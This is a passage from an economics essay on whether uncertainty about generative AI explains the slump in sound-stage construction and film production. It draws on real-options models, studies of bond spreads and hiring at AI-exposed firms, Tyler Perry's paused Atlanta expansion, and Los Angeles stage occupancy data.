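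A stage owner's decision to build depends on how much filming will move to AI tools, which depends partly on how many studios try them. If studios delay their AI systems to learn from each other, they may also delay the evidence that stage owners are waiting for. Investment in stages could then freeze partly because studios are waiting for one another. Stage owners can still learn from bookings at existing stages, which reflect shifts in demand without anyone having to build a new one.

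### Whether a freeze survives in the whole economy

When firms in one industry stop investing, they free workers, materials and savings for other industries. Economists disagree about how much this offsets the freeze, depending on how strongly they think investment responds to interest rates.

Khan and Thomas (2007), in *Idiosyncratic Shocks and the Role of Nonconvexities in Plant and Aggregate Investment Dynamics*, modelled plants that pay a fixed cost each time they make a large investment. These plants invest in bursts, which can coincide. With wages and interest rates held fixed, the bursts make total investment swing in ways that a model with smooth investment does not produce. When Khan and Thomas let wages and interest rates adjust, those extra swings vanished. Households prefer steady consumption, so interest rates rise when many plants want to invest at once and fall when few do.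 Plants change their plans in response, which spreads the bursts out.

Their result concerns fixed costs and changes in productivity, not the rise in uncertainty that would cause a freeze. *Really Uncertain Business Cycles* (Bloom, Floetotto and colleagues, 2018) models such a rise. Wages and interest rates can adjust in this model, unlike in the one behind Bloom's 2009 estimates, but a rise in uncertainty still cuts GDP by around 2.5%. Firms pause both hiring and investment. Productivity growth also falls, because the best plants stop expanding and the worst stop shrinking.

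The variance of unexpected changes in productivity at US manufacturing plants, a measure of uncertainty, rose by 76% between 2005–06 and 2008–09, according to census records. Uncertainty was also higher in individual industries when they were growing slowly, even after allowing for the national cycle. Slumps may cause some of this uncertainty rather than result from it. Uncertainty alone also couldn't reproduce the path of consumption, so Bloom and colleagues added ordinary bad news, and they conclude that recessions combine the two. AI would probably bring both to film, since it lowers expected stage income and makes it less certain.

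Later work has mostly weakened the case that interest rates smooth out the effect of firms' delays on total investment. In the published version of the Khan–Thomas model, a fall of one percentage point in the interest rate would raise firms' investment by almost 500% if nothing else changed. In more recent models the figure is 5–8%. Winberry (2021), in *Lumpy Investment, Business Cycles, and Stimulus Policy*, built a model that matches how interest rates have actually moved, and in it the timing of firms' large investments again affects the total. Lee (2026) gives a reason firms might stop and restart together. Large firms respond little to interest rates, and pausing costs them nothing, while bringing an investment forward means paying the fixed cost early. Fang finds that a cut in interest rates raises investment 63% less when firms' fortunes are highly volatile (the 80th percentile of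 volatility) than when they are stable (the 20th).

A film industry is too small to affect national interest rates, so much of this dispute doesn't apply to it. If Khan and Thomas are right, savings that would have paid for film stages go to warehouses or factories instead, so total investment barely changes even though the stages don't get built. National figures are therefore a poor way to detect a freeze in film.

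Spending on AI infrastructure could crowd out investment in other industries even if firms faced no uncertainty. Data center developers compete with stage builders for land, electricians, power connections and finance. If this competition raises the cost of a stage from 100 to 110 and the discount rate from 8% to 9%, the annual income needed to break even rises from 8 to 9.9. A company guaranteed to earn 9 a year from a stage would have built it before these increases but would not build it now.

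Crowding out and a freeze have different remedies. Cheaper credit or more available electricians would lead a crowded-out film company to invest again, but news that AI won't replace filming would not. If AI progress stalled, stage owners would stop waiting, and lower spending on data centers would cut their costs. If progress sped up, both problems would get worse. Crowding out also interferes with the smoothing that Khan and Thomas describe, because interest rates may not fall when film companies stop borrowing if data center developers borrow more.

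### How long investment stays at zero

A long gap in construction doesn't by itself mean that firms are waiting. Suppose the stock of stages that owners want falls once, by a share $x$, and never recovers. They can't sell the surplus, so they let it wear out. If assets wear out at rate $\delta$ and nobody replaces them, the stock after $t$ years is $e^{-\delta t}$ of what it was. It reaches the new target, $1 - x$, when

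$$t = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)$$

Until then, gross investment (all spending on new assets, including replacements) is zero.

| Fall in the desired stock | Buildings, δ = 5% | Equipment, δ = 15% | Software, δ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 years | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 4.5 years | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 40% | 10.2 years | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 75% | 27.7 years | 9.2 | 4.6 |

The same 20% fall stops construction for four and a half years but software purchases for under nine months. Abel and Eberly derive this sort of pause for a single firm in *A Unified Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*. If a firm can't recover the full cost of its assets, it should neither buy nor sell under a range of conditions. Investment across a real industry seldom falls to exactly zero, because some owners need a stage in a particular place while others have too many.

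Growth in demand shortens the pause and decline lengthens it. If the desired stock grows at a rate $g$ after its initial fall, $\delta + g$ replaces $\delta$ in the formula. For buildings and a 20% fall, growth of 2% a year shortens the pause to 3.2 years, and a decline of 2% a year extends it to 7.4. If the desired stock keeps shrinking at 5% a year, wear never eliminates the excess and nobody builds again. If owners convert 3% of stages a year to warehouses or data centers, the pause falls from 4.5 years to 2.8.

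Uncertainty can clear before surplus stages wear out. A court ruling might settle a question in 18 months, during which only about 7% of stages would wear out. If the ruling favours film-makers, owners start building straight away, whatever the formula gives, and they also catch up on replacements. After a two-year freeze, the stock is 9.5% below target, and replacing that within a year, on top of the usual 5%, would nearly triple normal investment. When a pause ends because surplus stages have worn out, there is no such burst, and investment returns to the replacement level of a smaller industry, 20% lower than before.

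Lasting uncertainty can reduce the desired stock. Caballero and Pindyck estimate that doubling uncertainty raises the required return by a fifth, so rents must be a fifth higher before anyone builds. If the elasticity of demand is 2, film-makers would then want about 31% fewer stages. If the extra uncertainty were permanent, building would stop for 7.3 years and then resume. The freeze ends when the uncertainty clears or enough stages have worn out, whichever comes first.

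### Conditions for a freeze

Before calling a slump a freeze, an analyst should check the following.

1. The threat hits most of the industry at once. Otherwise the firms that escape it will go on building.
2. Most of the cost is sunk, and buyers outside the industry would pay little for the assets.
3. Firms will learn something useful while they wait. If the news comes from outside, its timing sets the length of the freeze. If it comes only from the industry's own projects, somebody has to go first, and the freeze may last longer than it should.
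4. No firm gains much by being first. A single permit and four eager rivals are enough to start a race.
5. Existing assets can carry the work for now. Idle capacity and slow wear keep rents below the threshold, while software ages too fast to support a long pause.
6. New projects would pay at current interest rates and building costs if the threat disappeared, and firms could raise the money. If not, the cause may be crowding out or a lack of credit.
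7. The slump is longer or deeper than wear alone would produce. A fifth fewer stages needed, for good, means four and a half years without construction even if every owner is certain about the future.

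## Testing whether firms are in fact waiting

A company's accounts show what it spent but not why it held back, so economists look for waiting indirectly. They check whether firms invest less when they are more uncertain, whether the drop is larger for spending that firms can't recover, and whether it reverses when the uncertainty clears. Economists had run such tests on oil wells, factories and listed companies for years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

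### Uncertainty and investment before generative AI

The oil industry offers the cleanest test, because a driller can postpone a well but can't recover the cost of drilling it. Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, compared drilling in Texas with the oil price volatility traders expected, inferred from the prices of options on oil futures. Drillers responded to changes in expected volatility about as much as a real options model predicts, and failing to respond would have cost them a significant amount. Volatility calculated from past prices explained the drilling less well.

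No Texas driller is large enough to move the world price of oil, so a driller's own troubles can't make that price volatile. The price is also public, so economists can distinguish firms that drill less because oil is cheap from firms that drill less because its price is unpredictable. There is no market price for the risk that AI will leave sound stages unused, so tests of whether firms are waiting because of AI have to use rougher measures.

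Bloom (2009), in *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks*, studied the whole US economy. He identified 17 jumps in stock-market volatility between 1962 and 2008, including those after the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. After such a jump, industrial production fell by about 1% within four months and was rebounding after seven. A rise in interest rates lowered production much more gradually, over two to three years. In Bloom's model, the rebound is quick because firms catch up on postponed hiring and investment once the uncertainty passes. Bloom controls for the level of share prices, but this may not capture all the bad news that wars and oil shocks bring apart from uncertainty.

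Uncertainty about government policy seems to affect investment more slowly. *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (Gulen and Ion, 2016) uses an index that tracks newspaper coverage of policy uncertainty, expiring tax laws and disagreement among forecasters. When the index doubles, firms' quarterly investment rates fall by 8.7% on average, according to Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017). The decline deepens for four or five quarters and can last for eight. It is larger for firms whose investments are harder to reverse, as real options theory predicts. But a shortage of money could produce the same pattern, because assets that are hard to resell also make poor collateral.

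Handley and Li (2020), in *Measuring the Effects of Firm Uncertainty on Economic Activity*, measured each firm's uncertainty by counting words such as "uncertain" and "uncertainty" in its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They used about a million reports that 41,418 firms filed between 1994 and 2016. Periods of high uncertainty reduced investment rates by 0.5% and employment growth by 1.4%. Uncertainty had a much larger effect on how firms responded to rising sales. Uncertain firms increased investment only about half as much as usual and increased employment 30% less.

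Managers might write "uncertain" when they mean "bad". Handley and Li partly address this by comparing plants within the same firm in the same year, which removes the effect of anything that affects the whole firm. A lack of cash is also an unlikely explanation for investment's weak response to sales, since a firm short of cash should be especially quick to invest when more comes in.

The most direct approach is to ask managers. Bloom, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *2020 Klein Lecture—Investment and Subjective Uncertainty*, used a US Census Bureau survey of about 25,000 manufacturing plants. They measured uncertainty by the spread of five possible outcomes that managers gave for the next year's sales, with a probability for each. A two-standard-deviation rise in uncertainty was associated with about 6% less investment, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Investment and Subjective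 Uncertainty*. The more uncertain plants also grew more slowly, so some of that 6% may reflect poor prospects. But they used more rented equipment and more temporary workers, which would be surprising if their managers had given up on a line of business.

All of these except Kellogg's driller study leave some doubt about cause and effect. Stein and Stone (2013), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment, Hiring, and R&D*, addressed this by using firms' differing exposure to energy prices and exchange rates. High oil prices hurt airlines and help refiners, but volatile oil prices increase uncertainty for both. According to Handley and Li, Stein and Stone found that higher expected volatility reduces both investment and hiring.

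There is good evidence that uncertainty delays investment, though it typically causes a moderate cut rather than a halt. This evidence also suggests what to look for when the cause of a slump is disputed.

| What an economist could observe | Waiting | Giving up | Lacking funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment when sales rise | Reacts weakly | Reacts normally in the lines the firm keeps | Reacts strongly, because sales bring cash |
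| Assets with low resale value | Firms cut these most | No clear pattern | Firms cut these most, because lenders won't accept them as security |
| Renting and temporary staff | Rise | Flat or falling | Renting may rise, because it saves cash |
| Good news that settles the question | Investment surges | Little change, unless the news restores the project's value | Little change until lenders relent |

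### Exposed firms after ChatGPT

*Awaiting the prompt? Generative AI uncertainty and firm-level investment* (Gandhi, Kedia, Lu, Pan and Wei, 2026), which Tewari cites on unknown parameters, is the study that bears most directly on AI. Tewari reports that Gandhi et al. interpret the cut in investment at exposed firms as waiting, but does not give the size of the cut. The finding suggests that exposed firms may be delaying investment, but an analyst cannot use it to estimate how much less they are investing.

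Investors' reactions are better documented. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) scored firms by the share of their workers' tasks that generative AI could affect. A portfolio that bought shares in highly exposed firms and bet against less exposed ones gained 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. The gain was larger for firms with more data of their own, and the firms' later hiring and profits were consistent with their being able to replace labour with technology.

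Bond investors reacted less favorably to the same kind of firm. Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, used the same exposure scores to study 10,245 bonds from 800 non-financial US firms between 2021 and 2024. They measured each bond's credit spread, the extra yield that investors demand over a US government bond of the same maturity. After ChatGPT's release, spreads widened by 6.2 to 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for each standard deviation of exposure, relative to less exposed firms. The average spread was 149 basis points. Almost all of the effect came from exposure in core tasks, the ones central to an occupation.

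AI can raise the value of a firm's shares while lowering the value of its debt. Suppose a firm's assets are worth 100 for certain and it owes 90, so its shares are worth 10. AI then makes the assets worth either 140 or 70 with equal odds, which raises their average value to 105. The expected value of the shares rises to 0.5 × 50 = 25, but the expected value of the debt falls to 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 70 = 80, because shareholders receive any value above 90 while lenders bear any shortfall below it.

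Rising share prices are evidence against reading *Awaiting the prompt?* as showing that exposed firms cut investment because their businesses had become worthless. They don't rule out a narrower reading, in which a firm gains from replacing staff and no longer plans to invest in the offices and equipment those staff used.

The bond evidence fits uncertainty, but not obviously the kind that makes waiting worthwhile. Gandhi and colleagues found that option prices implied more volatility in exposed firms' shares, and that the increase was concentrated in options that insure against very large falls. That looks more like the sudden-loss model, in which projects mostly lose value, than the fluctuation model. Waiting for the next AI model would not have resolved the uncertainty either. Bond spreads widened by a further 1.6 to 2.7 basis points per standard deviation of exposure with each of five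 major releases from ChatGPT to GPT-4o, in May 2024.

Some evidence also points against an investment freeze. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, measured how closely each US listed firm's share price moves with the growth of AI use, using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models. Firms whose share prices were one standard deviation more sensitive to overall AI use had about 9% higher growth in capital spending.

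This needn't contradict *Awaiting the prompt?*, because the two measures pick out different firms. A high workforce score means that AI could do much of what a firm's employees do. A share price that rises with AI use means that investors expect the firm to benefit, and such firms probably include some suppliers of chips, servers or electricity. Whether "AI-exposed firms" appear to be investing more or less therefore depends on the measure. For film and creative services, the workforce score better reflects the threat to owners of conventional assets.

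### Whether dearer borrowing explains the cut

Exposed firms paid more to borrow, which is reason enough to invest less. The question is whether 8 basis points is enough to matter.

Without uncertainty, a stage that costs 100 and wears out at 5% a year has to earn 13 in its first year to break even at a discount rate of 8%. If the company borrows half the cost and its spread widens by 8 basis points, its discount rate rises by 4 basis points and the break-even income rises to 13.04. With an elasticity of demand of 2, film-makers then want about 0.6% fewer stages. Normal construction replaces only 5% of the stock a year, so if owners made the whole adjustment at once, construction would be 12% lower for a single year and then about 0.6% lower.

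So a wider spread could cause a visible dip in the first year, but it can't explain a shortfall that lasts. The dip could be larger for the most exposed firms. Gandhi and colleagues found that, before adjusting for other differences, spreads for the most exposed fifth of firms rose 41 basis points relative to those for the least exposed fifth. By the same arithmetic, an increase of that size would reduce the stock by about 3%, or some 60% of one year's construction.

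Uncertainty has a larger effect. In the fluctuation model, that 4-basis-point increase raises the return needed to build from 13.12% to 13.17%, while an increase in volatility from 20% to 21% raises it to 13.4%. The two explanations also overlap, since Gandhi and colleagues argue that uncertainty widened the spreads.

The estimate that exposed firms pay $1.39 billion more interest a year overstates the immediate burden. It applies the 8-basis-point increase in spreads to all $1.74 trillion of these firms' outstanding bonds, but the bonds in the sample pay fixed interest. A wider spread lowers the value of existing bonds but doesn't raise a firm's interest payments until it borrows again. It raises the cost of new projects immediately.

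A better test would look at exposed firms that don't need to borrow. If investment fell as much at firms with plenty of cash as at firms with weak credit, and fell most in assets with low resale value, waiting is the likelier cause. If it fell mostly at firms with weak credit, where spreads widened most, borrowing costs are the likelier cause.

### Hiring as an investment

Hiring is partly irreversible too, because an employer can't recover what it spends on recruitment, training and dismissal. Suppose a studio is considering hiring a junior artist for five years. Recruiting and training cost $20,000, dismissal costs $5,000, and the artist brings in $8,000 a year more than they are paid, ignoring interest. There is a 40% chance that AI takes over the work after the first year and the studio dismisses the artist.

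$$\text{Hire now} = 8 + 0.6 \times 32 - 20 - 0.4 \times 5 = 5.2$$

$$\text{Wait a year} = 0.6 \times (32 - 20) = 7.2$$

The hire is worthwhile, but waiting is better. Waiting costs 8 in lost income and saves 0.4 × (20 + 5) = 10 on average, so the studio should delay whenever the chance of substitution is above 32%. If it could use a freelancer who costs 2 to take on and nothing to let go, waiting would save only 0.8, and the studio should hire at once. Plants in the Census survey that faced uncertainty similarly relied on temporary workers.

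The example also suggests that waiting reduces junior hiring first. A senior artist who brings in 30 a year is worth hiring immediately even if recruitment costs 50 and dismissal 15, since waiting saves only 26. But a firm that has permanently decided to use AI for its junior work also stops hiring juniors, so a fall in junior hiring alone doesn't show that firms are waiting.

Borri and colleagues have the largest recent data set, with 34.8 million US job advertisements from 1,784 listed firms and their subsidiaries. They measured how each firm's share price moves with the use of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. They then compared job advertisements before and after Anthropic released a much more capable coding agent, Claude Code 2.0, in September 2025. Before the release, more and less sensitive firms advertised at similar rates. Over the next six months,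 growth in advertisements was 4.7% lower for each additional standard deviation of sensitivity. The drop was in non-senior jobs, with no statistically significant change in senior ones.

Three details make this look more like substitution than waiting. First, the gap was still 4.3% after nine months. Industrial production was rebounding by that point after Bloom's shocks, although a freeze would also persist if the uncertainty remained. Second, advertisements that asked for skill with AI tools barely fell, while the rest fell by 5.2%. Third, the firms most sensitive to agents didn't cut capital spending once Borri and colleagues controlled for their sensitivity to AI in general. Firms that were merely uncertain should have paused both hiring and capital spending.

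Other studies have also found weaker junior hiring. Borri and colleagues cite a 2026 study of payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found slower employment growth among young workers in exposed occupations, mostly because employers hired fewer of them. They also cite Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found a relative decline in junior employment at firms that had begun recruiting people to integrate generative AI. Those firms had already committed to AI, so they do not seem to have been waiting to see whether it works.

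Some employers expect to need fewer people but have not yet acted on that expectation. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 corporate executives, who on balance expected AI to reduce total employment slightly in the near term. Larger companies expected to cut routine clerical jobs, and smaller ones to add technical jobs. An employer who expects to cut clerical posts next year has a good reason not to fill a vacancy this year, since the new clerk would leave before the company recovered the cost of recruitment. That reason holds even if the employer is certain about AI's effects. To find out how much hiring restraint comes from waiting to see what AI will do, researchers would have to ask employers whether they would resume hiring if AI progress stalled.

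Some of the decline started too early for ChatGPT to be the cause. US job openings peaked at about 12 million in March 2022, the month the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and eight months before ChatGPT's release. The link between AI and weaker hiring is also older than generative AI. Borri and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo, which found that workplaces with more AI exposure had cut hiring for jobs unrelated to AI.

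Gandhi and colleagues cite a news report that advertisements for the entry-level jobs most exposed to AI fell 35% between 2023 and 2025. The count begins after the hiring boom had ended, and without knowing how much advertisements for less exposed jobs changed, a reader can't tell how much of the fall to attribute to AI.

### How the tests can mislead

ChatGPT arrived during the sharpest rise in US interest rates in decades. Comparing exposed and unexposed firms in the same month removes any effect of higher rates that was equal across both groups. It doesn't remove the extra effect on exposed firms if they are more sensitive to rates, for example because more of their expected profits lie far in the future. Bloom's estimates imply that a rate increase depresses output for two to three years, so the 2022 increases would still have been reducing output in the period when an economist would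 look for the effect of ChatGPT.

The bond study handles this problem fairly well. Rates had been rising since March 2022, but by July exposed firms' spreads had not widened relative to other firms'. They began to widen in the month ChatGPT was released. When Gandhi and colleagues repeated the test as if ChatGPT had been released a year earlier, they found no effect. A drop in investment is harder to date because companies approve projects long before they pay for them, so spending in early 2023 partly reflects budgets set before firms had heard of ChatGPT. It would be useful to check whether the firms that now score highest for AI exposure also cut investment more than others when rates rose in earlier decades.

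Exposure scores are high for work done at a computer, so they pick out software and other technology companies, which had their own reasons to cut back after 2022 because they had hired heavily during the pandemic. When Gandhi and colleagues compared firms only with others in the same industry and month, the estimated effect on spreads in their firm-level data fell from 10.9 to 7.2 basis points, so about a third of it came from differences between industries. The remaining effect is reassuring, but these industry groups are broad, and a visual effects company has little in common with a cinema chain.

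Hiring studies also have difficulty separating waiting from other reasons for cutting back. Columbia Business School's *Mixed Signals* describes a fall in hiring at highly exposed firms after ChatGPT's release. Most of these firms shifted their remaining hiring towards senior staff, but those that spend heavily on research and development cut hiring at all levels while asking for more AI skills. Cuts at every level could come from technology firms correcting earlier over-hiring, or from firms holding back while they work out which jobs they will need.

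The scores also vary little between firms. The average firm in the bond study scores 0.34, with a standard deviation of only 0.055, so firms typically differ from the average by about five or six percentage points of the workforce's tasks. Borri and colleagues found that scores based on occupations did little to predict changes in job advertisements after allowing for other characteristics of the firm. Their own measure, based on share prices, avoids that weakness, but share prices reflect everything investors know, including hiring plans that have nothing to do with AI. Comparing firms before and after a single release helps, as long as nothing else that autumn affected the same firms.

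A firm's recorded investment can fall because it has switched to rented software, even if it isn't waiting. Firms record a machine or a purchased software licence as investment, but a monthly subscription as a running cost. Suppose a studio spends 7 a year on equipment and 3 on software licences, then replaces the licences with AI subscriptions at the same price. Its recorded investment falls by 30%, though it spends as much as before and has delayed nothing. Baslandze and colleagues found that most companies use AI mainly through subscriptions, and that the typical firm has added little capital for it, unlike firms in earlier waves of technology.

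Adding subscriptions and rental payments back to investment would show whether total spending has fallen. It wouldn't entirely settle whether firms are waiting, because the Census survey found that firms rent more when they are uncertain. A studio may subscribe to a video generator month by month, instead of building its own system, because it doesn't yet know which tool will last. In that case uncertainty has lowered the studio's recorded investment, but the studio is still getting its work done.

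Firms may be holding back investment because of uncertainty about something other than AI. Policy uncertainty reached almost 3.5 times its historical average in 2025, the highest on record, according to *The cost of policy uncertainty on investment*, a report for the International Chamber of Commerce. If Gulen and Ion's estimate holds for an increase this large, policy uncertainty alone would cut investment by about 15%. Most of the surge came in the first half of 2025, and the effect builds for four or five quarters, so it would have been near its worst in the months after Claude Code 2.0 came out.

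Comparing firms exposed to generative AI with unexposed firms would remove most of the effect of tariffs and elections, provided these worry both groups equally. An industry's total spending does not allow that comparison, so an analyst who sees investment fall in 2025 or 2026 has to show that the industry was waiting on AI and not on trade policy.

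## Is the slump in film and creative services a freeze?

Studies of listed firms have to use spending, bond prices and job advertisements to infer whether firms are delaying investment. The evidence from film is more direct, because one large investor stopped building and publicly said AI was the reason.

### Tyler Perry's expansion

Tyler Perry makes films and television series at his studio on a former army post in Atlanta, and he rents its stages to other producers. He bought the land for $30 million in 2015 and opened the studio with 12 stages in 2019. He meant to add more in 2022 but held off because of supply-chain problems and inflation, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. By early 2024 he planned an $800 million expansion, with 12 more stages and a much bigger backlot (permanent outdoor sets). *Tyler Perry Halts $800 Million Studio Expansion Plans After Seeing OpenAI's Sora*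 quotes an interview in which he said he had been planning the expansion for four years.

On 15 February 2024 OpenAI showed Sora, a model that could generate up to a minute of realistic video from a written description. A week later Perry told The Hollywood Reporter that his studio expansion was "currently and indefinitely on hold because of Sora and what I'm seeing". He had heard for a year that such tools were coming, but the demonstrations shocked him. According to TheWrap's *Tyler Perry Halts $800 Million Expansion of Atlanta Studio*, he said he would no longer have to go to Colorado for a scene in the snow, because he could type it. He also said that if a pilot that costs $15 million or $35 million can be made for a fraction of that, companies will choose the cheaper way (Mollman, 2024, *OpenAI’s latest tool prompts TV and movie mogul to halt $800M studio*).

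"On hold" suggests he might build later. But in the same interview he said he felt bad about not hiring construction workers for the expansion "because there is no need to do it", which sounds like he has given up on the project.

His actions since then have looked more like waiting. He still has the land, and in July 2026 his studio announced that it was converting an existing stage for virtual production, in which actors perform in front of a large LED screen showing a digital setting. Sicurella (2026), in *Tyler Perry Studios adds virtual production-enabled soundstage*, reports that the stage should open by the end of the year. The studio's partner, Synapse Virtual Production, uses AI-supported tools to design and capture the settings. Perry said he was "paying close attention to what these tools can do" and wanted to keep crews working.

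Converting one stage costs much less than building twelve, and the building stays useful if the screen turns out to be a mistake. The conversion is like the pilots in Tewari's model because it lets Perry learn about the new technology before he commits a large sum.

Perry has not avoided large projects altogether. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Fresh plans emerge for entertainment district near Tyler Perry Studios* (2025) reports that his property adviser was a contact on a state filing for a 1.3 million square foot entertainment district on 38 acres beside the studio. The plan includes a theatre, shops and offices, and could be complete by January 2028. The district would last as long as a sound stage, but its income would depend on visitors rather than on how people make films. However, a filing costs little, and Perry had wanted a similar project since 2015.

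Perry's other recent news has less to do with AI. In August 2026 the studio started a division for independent film-makers (Sicurella, 2026, *Tyler Perry Studios launches division to champion new filmmakers*). In September Perry, who is 57, said he would move to Puerto Rico in 2027 and slow down. A person close to the studio said it would neither close nor relocate (Sicurella, 2026, *Tyler Perry plans to relocate to Puerto Rico*). A founder who is slowing down has a reason not to start an $800 million project, whatever he thinks of AI.

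Perry also had reason to wait because, in the year before his announcement, five new studios had opened in Georgia and media companies were cutting their spending. If the expansion would earn 12% of its cost when fully booked, like the stage in the opening example, it would bring in $96 million a year. At a discount rate of 8%, a year's delay would save him $64 million, so he would gain from delay if the new stages were less than two-thirds full. If they were only a quarter full, as one owner estimated for Georgia as a whole in late 2025, he would gain $40 million a year by not building, even if AI video did not exist. Perry's own productions would probably have kept his stages busier than that.

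Sora probably did prompt the announcement, given that it came within a week. The length of the pause, now almost three years, is much weaker evidence about AI, because a weak market would have kept the project on hold anyway.

### Stages, bookings and spending

Los Angeles County has 8.3 million square feet of sound stages, more than anywhere else. The UK has 7.7 million, Ontario 3.7 million, Georgia 3.5 million, New York 3.4 million and British Columbia 2.3 million, according to FilmLA (2026), the Los Angeles film office. The UK and New York have both doubled their space in five years. Together they have added about 5.5 million square feet, two-thirds of Los Angeles County's total.

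FilmLA also collects figures from 17 studio owners, who hold about three-quarters of the county's certified stage space. A shoot day is one crew filming for one day.

| Year | Average occupancy | Shoot days on stages | Of which television series | Of which feature films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 95% | 14,491 | 10,582 | 480 |
| 2019 | 93% | 12,308 | 7,774 | 293 |
| 2020 | 94% | 6,191 | 4,425 | 146 |
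| 2021 | 93% | 11,808 | 7,127 | 367 |
| 2022 | 90% | 10,356 | 6,901 | 344 |
| 2023 | 69% | 8,671 | 5,318 | 316 |
| 2024 | 63% | 7,940 | 4,070 | 403 |
| First half of 2025 | 62% | | | |

Occupancy counts every rented stage, even if nobody is filming on it. In 2020, when the pandemic halved filming, occupancy was 94%. Series used a third fewer days in 2022 than in 2018, but occupancy stayed at about 90%. The collapse in occupancy in 2023 was therefore partly a delayed response, as tenants stopped paying for space they had been using less and less.

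Occupancy differed widely between owners. *Los Angeles Soundstages Stay One-Third Empty as Slump Continues* (Gerrity, 2026) reports that Warner Bros. Discovery filled 91% of its Burbank stages in 2025 and often had to turn shows away from its main lot. Hudson Pacific Properties, a listed landlord, reported about 67% occupancy for the year. Its best Hollywood lots were 86% full and its Quixote stages 53%.

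Filming outside the studios is also falling. FilmLA counted 4,171 days of location filming in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 29% below the five-year average (Fuster, 2026, *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3*). A county analysis found that theatrical film production in Los Angeles fell 52% between 2019 and 2025, and that the entertainment industry lost more than a third of its peak employment (Hall, 2026, *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis*).

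Georgia had 280 productions and $2 billion of direct spending in the year to June 2026, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia film sector sees rise in production, spending* (2026). The number of productions rose slightly from the year before, but spending was less than half the record $4.4 billion the state announced for fiscal 2022. In the third quarter of 2026, Georgia rose to third place in an industry tracker's ranking for films and scripted television, according to *What’s filming in Georgia?* (Ho, 2026).

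Britain recovered faster and then slipped. Spending on film and high-end television production there rose 31% to £5.6 billion in 2024, according to the British Film Institute (BFI), and then to £6.8 billion in 2025. Film spending reached a record £2.8 billion that year, according to the trade publication IBC. In the first half of 2026 the total fell to £2.7 billion, from £3.2 billion a year earlier (Prolific North's *Bright spots but overall 16.6% drop in UK film and high-end TV*, 2026). Television accounts for most of that drop, since film spending fell only 6%.

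Owners rarely announce that they have cancelled a soundstage, so a list of stalled projects is bound to be incomplete. The projects below come from FilmLA's list of planned studios, press reports and the data center plans discussed earlier.

| Project | Stages | Status | Apparent reason for any delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyler Perry Studios, Atlanta | 12 | On hold since February 2024 | Owner cites AI |
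| Radford, Los Angeles | 2 to 7 | Undecided; the previous owner defaulted | Debt |
| Television City, Los Angeles | 15 | Seeking planning permission while lenders force a sale | Debt |
| Fox, Los Angeles | 9 | Seeking planning permission | None given |
| Wycombe, England | 8 | New owner plans a data center | First developer collapsed; uncertain demand for stages |
| Stocker Street, Los Angeles | 5 | Due to break ground in late 2026 and open in 2029 | |
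| Echelon, Hollywood | 5 | Under construction | |

Perry is the only owner in the table who has blamed AI.

### The rival explanations

The simplest explanation is that investors built too many stages. They committed money when Los Angeles stages were more than 90% full and Georgia's were all busy, but a stage takes about two years to build, so much of the new space arrived after the boom. If this is right, we would expect high vacancy and almost no construction for years, whatever happens to AI. Occupancy has fallen from a normal 93% to 62%, so owners have about 50% more space than they need. If stages wear out at 5% a year and demand stays flat, that surplus will take eight years to disappear. But shoot days also fell, which overbuilding alone cannot explain.

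The 2023 strikes best explain the timing of the slump. Writers were on strike from 2 May to 27 September, and actors from 14 July to 9 November. Occupancy fell 21 percentage points that year, three-quarters of the total fall since 2022. But strikes only postpone work, so occupancy should have recovered in 2024 as studios caught up, and instead it fell another six points.

Cuts by streaming companies fit more of the evidence. The companies bid against each other for series until about 2022, when investors began to demand profits. If they then ordered less, series production should have fallen much more than film production, and the fall should have begun before the strikes and outlasted them. On Los Angeles stages, series lost 2,831 shoot days between 2022 and 2024, but the total fell by 2,416 because feature films and commercials grew. FilmLA blames a worldwide reduction in production along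 with the strikes.

Higher interest rates make a stage more expensive to own. With 5% wear a year, a rise in the discount rate from 6% to 8% raises the income a new stage needs from 11% of its cost to 13%. If the elasticity of demand is 2, film-makers would eventually want 28% fewer stages. But higher rates also discourage building, so existing stages should stay full and their rents should rise, and the opposite happened. Rates were not the main problem at Radford either. Its revenue covered only about 21% of the cost of its debt, according to The Real Deal (2026), and would have covered only about 42% if that cost had been halved.

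Producers have also moved to places that pay them more to film. Cornfield (2026), in *Trump Pushes Federal Film Tax Incentive as Hollywood Crisis Deepens*, counts 39 US states with incentives, and several other countries have national schemes. If production is moving, some places should gain what Los Angeles loses, and filming should respond when incentives change. British spending rose as production in Los Angeles shrank, and the property firm CBRE says production in the New York area is rising (Getlen, 2026, in *New York Area the Nation’s Most Promising for Film, TV Production*).

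California expanded its own tax credit in 2025. A year later, productions with the credit made up 40% of scripted location filming in Los Angeles, double their earlier share. Location days for television comedies rose from 79 to 193, but Fuster (2026) reports in *Los Angeles On-Location Production Sinks 12% Despite New Tax Credits* that reality television kept leaving. Incentives affect where people film, but they can't explain why British spending and Los Angeles filming both fell in 2026.

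Fear of AI could stop construction even if AI hasn't replaced any filming, because a stage has to earn back its cost over decades and every owner and lender sees the same AI demonstrations. Owners might also keep quiet about this fear, since mentioning it would lower the price of the stages they already have. So the lack of public statements like Perry's is only weak evidence that others don't share his view.

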